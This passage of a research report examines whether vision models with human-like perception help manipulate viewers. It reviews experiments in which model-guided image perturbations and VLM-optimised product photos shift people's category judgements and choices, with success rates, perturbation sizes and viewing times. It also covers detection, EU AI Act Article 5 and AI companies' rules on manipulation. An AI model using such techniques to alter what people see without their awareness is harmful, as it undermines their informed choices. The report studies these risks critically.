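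| Property of the encoder | Correlation with clicking score | Correlation with plausibility of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with THINGS judgements | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Agreement with Levels judgements of broadly different things | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Agreement with NIGHTS judgements | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | −0.48 | −0.60 |
| How concentrated its features' responses are within a picture | 0.91 | 0.99 |

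Encoders that grouped things into broad categories as people do had more understandable features, but agreeing with people about fine differences in appearance didn't help. This makes intuitive sense, because a feature that responds to animals is easier to name than one that responds to a certain balance of pose and colour.

But with six encoders, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% threshold. The correlation for THINGS is significant but the one for Levels is not, though both datasets test broad categories. The negative correlations for NIGHTS and ImageNet accuracy could be real, but six encoders are too few to confirm or rule them out. The labels used to train the older networks might also have produced both the human-like categories and the understandable features.

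Colin and colleagues propose training encoders on odd-one-out judgements to make their features easier to understand. They didn't test this, but repeating their experiments on encoders before and after AligNet training would test it. The proposal also conflicts with what helps search. Simple fine-tuning on the odd-one-out judgements in THINGS made encoders worse at finding garments. Fine-tuning on NIGHTS improved search, but NIGHTS showed no sign of being linked to understandable features.

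Most users will never see an encoder's features and care more about knowing when to trust its answers. Shared errors could help them judge this. In the earlier example of 200 silhouettes, the model was right on 125 of the 140 that the person named correctly (89%) and on 35 of the 60 that the person got wrong (58%). Someone who found a silhouette hard would therefore have good reason to doubt the model's answer. If the errors were independent, the model would be right 80% of the time in both cases, and the person could not use their own difficulty to judge its answer. However, shared errors also make the model less helpful on the pictures that people find hard.

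### Which uses call for human-like perception

Whether a developer should want human-like perception depends on who or what determines whether an answer is good. The last column of this table gives the reference observer for the evidence on each use.

| Use | What the model should match | Reference observer in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image search | What people find alike | NIGHTS annotators, where all of them agreed |
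| Compression | What viewers notice | Many raters, with Gemini and LPIPS standing in for them during training |
| Design checks | What the intended viewers will report | The most common answers of small groups, such as ten people for silhouettes |
| Measurement | The physical facts | Recorded counts and depths |
| Medical images | The correct diagnosis | The datasets' diagnostic labels |

A model used for measurement should be aligned to the physical facts, even though training on the human judgements in NIGHTS improved most of the counting and depth scores. Those judgements were useful because they made the model more accurate, and the developer should stop using them once they no longer do. In a design check, by contrast, a model that became more accurate than the design's audience would be a worse stand-in for them.

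The labels treated as fact in medical imaging are often human judgements. A specialist usually labels a retinal photograph by examining it, so a model trained on such labels is matching the judgement of trained observers. An online crowd would be a poor substitute because it lacks the specialist's training.

All the human judgements in the table are pooled. This matters little for compression, where a company sends the same file to millions of people, but more for design checks, because a chart that is clear to most of ten observers may be unreadable to a colour-blind reader. None of these studies measured whether a model fitted to a particular group's judgements would detect such a problem.

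A developer who needs both search and classification can use both the original encoder and the fine-tuned one. Sundaram and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, so a program could switch the added weights on to find similar pictures and off to identify a breed of dog. Switching is harder in a VLM, because its language model was trained on the original embeddings and may need retraining when they change.

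## Whether human-like perception makes users easier to manipulate

According to Nautilus's article on the York illusion study, models that predict how a design will look to people could improve medical displays and driver-assistance screens. The article also points out that their predictions of human errors could help people design better deceptions.

Perceptual manipulation means using the look of an image to change what people see or choose without them noticing how. Persuasion by argument, by contrast, gives people reasons they can examine and reject. A shop selling a chair can publish the results of a strength test, and a customer can ask who ran it. If the shop instead makes the chair look sturdier with edits to the photograph that are too slight to notice, the customer has nothing to question. Warm lighting falls somewhere in between, because the customer can see the light but may not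 realise how much it improves their opinion of the chair.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) adds that influence can arise without any identifiable person intending it. For example, a shopping site that automatically keeps whichever photograph sells best could end up using manipulative pictures even though nobody planned to.

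The worry about manipulation depends on three premises:

- A model that predicts what people see can guide a search for images that change what they see.
- Viewers can't detect the change.
- Someone gains by making it.

Human-like perception is itself the problem only if models with more human-like perception also guide the search better.

### Altered photographs seen for an instant

Most of the evidence comes from perturbations, small changes to an image that are chosen with a model's help and meant to alter what a viewer reports. Computer scientists first used them to fool neural networks, and for several years generally assumed that people were immune.

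Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) challenged that assumption in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They modified ten networks to blur pictures towards the edges, as the eye does, and altered photographs to mislead all ten at once. Then 38 people saw each photograph for about a fifteenth of a second and chose between two answers, such as cat and dog.

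A perturbation could cause mistakes just by making a picture messier, so the researchers also showed photographs with the same perturbation flipped upside down. A flipped perturbation has almost no effect on networks. Most people made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up, including 22 of the 35 who judged cats and dogs. In some trials neither answer was right, as when an aeroplane appeared and the choices were cat and dog. More than half the time, people then picked the answer that the perturbation favoured.

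The effect was modest. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports what appear to be the same data and puts the increase in errors over the upside-down version at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect also depended on limited viewing time, since people who could look for as long as they liked generally named the object correctly.

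### Small changes without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, each perturbed in a different direction, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. For that question, they deliberately used a photograph without a cat, such as one of an omelette, so that only the perturbations could favour one answer.

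In the experiment that best rules out other explanations, 389 people compared two versions of a picture, one altered towards one category and the other towards a different one. The researchers asked about both categories. If people had just preferred the sharper version, they would have chosen the same one each time, but their choices changed with the question.

With the smallest perturbation, which changed each colour value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, people chose the predicted picture 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to design the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. Larger perturbations had larger effects on people, but the average bias across all sizes was only about 5 to 7 percentage points.

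Veerabadran and colleagues worry that a weak effect on each person could add up across a population, because software can produce such images automatically. If 10,000 shoppers had no preference between two mugs, a 2-percentage-point shift would change the choices of 200 of them. But most shoppers have some preference. If only 1,000 were undecided and the rest were unaffected, the shift would change the choices of 20.

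*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* gives another reason for caution. It tested people on more conspicuous adversarial images, such as patterns that a network confidently labels as objects. People's agreement with the networks varied greatly between participants and images, and it fell almost to chance once the researchers controlled for details such as which answers participants could choose from. People had apparently been making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. Veerabadran and colleagues used two versions of the same photograph, so their results are less open to this objection, but the effects they found are also small.

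### Networks that see more as people do

Networks whose responses are closer to people's produced much larger effects. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary networks with "robustified" ones, which are trained to correctly classify pictures that have been altered to fool them. The changes that still fool them after training tend to affect people too.

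The researchers recruited 119 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. Perturbations designed with an ordinary network barely affected their answers. At the strongest main setting, perturbations designed with a robustified network led people to choose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 11%.

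The method also worked on photographs from the internet and social media, where people chose the intended category 55% of the time. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference. A network with milder robustness training was less closely aligned with people and much less effective at shifting their judgements.

This is the best evidence that human-like perception makes a model more useful to a manipulator. Veerabadran and colleagues also found a hint of this. When people compared pictures altered with two networks, they more often picked those altered with the network that relied more on shape, as human vision does.

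But Gaziv and colleagues made their networks more human-like by training them on ordinary category labels and altered pictures, not on perceptual judgements. A developer who refused to train on human similarity judgements would therefore not prevent anyone from building such a guide. These experiments also do not show whether training like DreamSim's or AligNet's would produce a better one.

They also leave some doubt about whether the viewers were fooled. If nine in ten people no longer see a dog in a picture, the picture may no longer show one. Elsayed and colleagues could argue that their pictures still showed the original object, because people saw it when they had time to look. For the pictures made with robustified networks, the new answer is wrong only when compared with the original photograph.

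### Whether viewers can detect the change

The strongest perturbations in the 2023 experiments were small but visible. Gaziv and colleagues limited the total change to each picture. If spread evenly, the maximum change would alter every colour value by about 8% of its full range, compared with less than 1% for the smallest perturbations in the omelette experiment. Viewers saw only the altered picture, with no original for comparison. They were asked to name the object, which they could do even if they noticed that the picture looked odd.

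In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (2025), Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues altered photographs to increase the activity of chosen neurons in three macaques while leaving nearby neurons mostly unaffected. They describe the changes as nearly imperceptible, yet some of the targeted neurons responded more strongly to the altered photographs than to any of the unaltered ones. The experiment measured neural activity, so it doesn't show that a person would see or choose anything differently.

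It would also be hard to repeat outside a laboratory. The team had to record from the same neurons the day before, and each photograph needed its own perturbation. Their model predicted that adding one fixed pattern to every photograph would have no effect on average.

A viewer may also notice a change without noticing its effect. Someone might see faint speckling in a photograph, attribute it to poor compression and still be swayed by it. People would also struggle to detect a small effect from their own choices. A person would need a record of about 2,400 choices to distinguish a 52% rate from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level.

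The second premise therefore holds best when the effects are weakest. The pictures that changed most people's answers had been altered more heavily, and nobody has yet shown that an invisible alteration can reliably affect what people choose in ordinary life.

### Images that push two people apart

A model of one person might help a manipulator more than a model of people in general. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* describes the most direct test of this. Its personalised digit classifiers learned from 116,715 answers from 246 people about ambiguous computer-generated digits.

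The steering experiment was much smaller, with 18 people. Each answered 500 questions, and the researchers fitted a network to the answers. They then paired the participants and generated about 180 new images for each pair, designed so that one person would see, say, a 3 and the other a 5.

With the personalised images, the two people each saw a different digit from the intended pair 3 percentage points more often than with the general images. When they split this way, each saw the digit intended for them 12 points more often. General images aren't made for anyone in particular, so about half of the splits should match the intended digits by chance. The personalised images may therefore have raised the rate to around 62%.

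This shows that a record of someone's judgements can help steer their later ones. The researchers write that their method could enable personalised manipulation. But the digits were visibly ambiguous, and the participants had no reason to prefer a 3 to a 5. The method predicted how each person would interpret an unclear picture, and there is no sign that it could change how someone interprets a clear one.

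Facial expressions matter more in everyday life, since people use them to decide whom to approach or trust. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 1,678 faces with ambiguous expressions. They showed 100 people faces for a fifth of a second each, asked them to choose among six emotions, and kept 22,450 answers from the 66 who passed attention checks.

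Deng and colleagues found that fitting a network to one person's answers improved its predictions by 1 to 3.5 percentage points over a network fitted to everyone. They did not make faces designed to push particular people towards particular answers. The small gain suggests that tailoring faces to individuals would add little here, at least with a few hundred answers per person.

### Teaching people to recognise moths and skin lesions

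The same technique can also help people recognise pictures correctly. *L-WISE* (Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues, 2024) used robustified networks to strengthen the features that made a picture of a dog, for example, look like a dog, instead of pushing it towards another category. People who saw animal photographs for a sixtieth of a second named 75% of the originals correctly and up to 84% of the enhanced versions.

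The researchers then used enhanced pictures to teach beginners to tell apart four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, or healthy and precancerous colon tissue. Early lessons used easy, strongly enhanced pictures, and later ones used harder pictures with less enhancement. The final test used only unaltered pictures, chosen at random. Guessing would give 25% on the moth and skin tests.

| Pictures used in the lessons | Moths | Skin lesions |
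|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Enhanced, with less enhancement over time | 58% | 45% |
| Easier pictures in random order, unaltered | 58% | 45% |
| Enhanced and ordered from easy to hard | 60% | 47% |

Talbot and colleagues report that accuracy above chance rose by 33% to 72% across the three subjects. For skin lesions, the 72% gain was a rise of 9 percentage points. The lessons also took 20% to 23% less time. Choosing easier pictures worked nearly as well as altering them, and the differences between the full method and its best single components were not statistically significant.

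This differs from manipulation because a student can know about the enhancement and wants to learn the right answer. But the result also shows that altered pictures can affect how people later judge unaltered ones, so a biased set of lessons could do lasting harm. Talbot and colleagues warn that their skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, so enhancement might teach doctors to expect melanoma to look as it does on pale skin. Strong enhancement also made harmless moles look like smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how much real moles vary.

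### From laboratory choices to purchases

A seller would only need to make a product look slightly more appealing, not make people mistake a dog for a crab, and has an obvious motive to do so. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) notes that roughly 23% of consumers made a purchase with AI assistance in December 2025, and that major AI companies are experimenting with sponsored content because their models are expensive to run. Altering pictures also takes little time or hardware, since Gaziv and colleagues could produce 100 perturbed pictures in under five minutes on a single processor.

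*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to shopping. The researchers took photographs of products, houses, hotels and job candidates and had an image generator revise them repeatedly, keeping the changes that made a VLM more likely to choose the picture. The edits could alter lighting, background or framing but had to leave the main subject recognisable. The edits significantly changed the choices of nine VLMs. They also changed people's choices in online experiments with 154 participants.

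This supports the first premise for realistic pictures, because a VLM's preferences guided the search and people responded to the result. But the changes, such as a new background, were easy to see, unlike a perturbation. Part of the effect may simply come from flattering the product, as photographers have always done, though software can now try many versions of every picture at very little cost.

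Many users will also let an assistant choose for them. If the assistant responds to flattering light as its user does, it can't protect the user from that influence. Cherep and colleagues tried to reduce the effect by making the backgrounds and other incidental features of competing pictures more alike before the vision-language model chose. This reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it.

Other research suggests that models are still bad at judging what persuades people. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) concludes that current models can't reason reliably about whether an image persuasively supports a message. *PVP* (2025) presents 28,454 images, made or chosen to support messages such as "Do not smoke", with persuasiveness ratings and information about the viewers' psychology. The methods it tested for matching images to viewers still had significant room for improvement.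 A seller can partly avoid this weakness by testing images on real customers, which requires no model of perception.

There is little evidence that AI-made images change what people actually buy. In an experiment described in *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), participants saw an AI-made advertisement beside a human-made one and said which they preferred, but this doesn't show what they would buy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* describes the effect of AI persuasion on real purchases, in realistic shops with large catalogues, as largely unexplored. There is more evidence about conversation than about images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a range of laboratory studies show that talking to an AI system can measurably change people's beliefs.

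A convincing test would be fairly simple. Researchers could give people money to spend in an online shop, randomly vary only the product photographs, and let them keep what they bought. Comparing ordinary professional photographs with model-optimised versions would show whether the optimisation affected what people bought. Asking people afterwards whether a picture had influenced them would show how many noticed.

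### Knowing human errors without sharing them

One reply to this worry is that a model can help manipulate people without having human-like perception. In Chen's experiments, models that judged illusions correctly could still estimate how often people would misjudge them. A manipulator could use those estimates to choose a misleading design. Making such a model's own answers more accurate wouldn't remove this ability.

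This weakens the safety case for avoiding human-like perception, but it doesn't reduce the danger. A model may be able to mislead people by using general knowledge about them, however the model itself sees. Gaziv and colleagues' results suggest that human-like responses still matter for fine changes to a picture, which are hard to design from general knowledge. A model that knows about the Ponzo illusion can suggest drawing converging lines, but it can't work out from that knowledge which details to alter in a particular photograph of a chair.

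### Using the same predictions to detect manipulation

Someone who can predict how a change to an image will affect viewers can also check images for changes that have that effect. A shopping site could run a model of human vision on a seller's photograph of a chair and on the manufacturer's original. If the model predicted that the chair would look much sturdier to people in the seller's version, the site could reject that picture or show both.

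The check would detect large effects much more easily than small ones. Talbot and colleagues tested how well a robustified network predicts human mistakes. Given one picture that someone had named correctly and one that someone had named incorrectly, the network gave the correctly named one the higher score 72% of the time. That is useful for ranking thousands of pictures by difficulty, but far too imprecise to detect a 2-point shift in one of them. A manipulator with access to the checking model could also search for pictures that pass.

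*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that participants could often anticipate how a network would label images designed to fool it, and suggests that human intuition might help defend against such attacks. But these attacks target machines, and we can hardly rely on people to spot a change meant to influence them without their noticing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that manipulation can be difficult to detect in practice.

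### How the risk depends on the reference observer

A model of the average observer suits a manipulator who wants to reach as many people as possible, because they can send everyone the same altered picture. The picture will work less well on people who see differently from the average. It is also easier to investigate, since a journalist or regulator can download the same file and test it.

Aligning a model to physical facts protects users better than aligning it to human perception. An assistant that reads a chair's dimensions and load rating can report them regardless of how warm the lighting is. But this protects only people who consult the assistant. A general-purpose VLM that measures accurately for one customer can also predict human errors for a manipulator. Only a narrow tool, such as a program that only measures lengths, would be of little use for manipulation.

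A model of one person's perception could in principle be the most dangerous kind, because everyone might see a different picture and outsiders would find it difficult to discover what any one person had been shown. Such a model requires data about that person, and even hundreds of answers have so far produced only modest gains. But a shopping or social media company could collect comparable records from ordinary clicks, without running an experiment.

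Personal details alone would probably help a manipulator less. Chen's persona prompts seldom made models answer more like the people described, so a manipulator who knew only someone's age and diagnosis would learn little beyond the textbook facts. But those facts can be enough. A company that knew a customer was colour-blind could print the link for cancelling a subscription in a shade of green that he can't distinguish from its red background. An assistant with the same information could find the link for him.

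This is a good reason to let users control the record of how they see. The man with the two wires benefits when his assistant knows about his colour vision, but not when the assistant's owner passes that information to advertisers.

### What the rules cover

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. This applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban took effect in February 2025.

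The Act clearly covers images. Its introductory text mentions image and video stimuli that people cannot perceive, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples such as pictures flashed too quickly to register and pictures hidden inside other pictures. The introductory text also says that common and lawful advertising practices are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so flattering lighting in an ordinary advert is probably allowed.

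The requirement of significant harm can exclude weak effects. A perturbation that led 20 extra shoppers in 10,000 to buy one mug instead of a similar one would be hidden and deliberate, but it would be hard to show that it significantly harmed anyone. An altered picture that led patients to overlook a warning on a medicine would be a much clearer case of significant harm.

AI companies also set rules on manipulation for their own models. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by psychological manipulation, and they restrict help with political manipulation aimed at particular people or groups. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says that its model Claude should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.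 It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign.

Neither company's passages on manipulation mention images specifically, but their wording is general enough to include them. The disclosure test suits perceptual manipulation particularly well, because a change usually stops being hidden once someone mentions it. These passages mainly govern how the model itself treats people. When a seller asks for help with a persuasive photograph, the model instead has to weigh the possible harm, and most such requests are ordinary. A seller who used an open network to alter the picture would avoid both companies' rules, but Article 5 would still apply if the system was used on customers in the EU.
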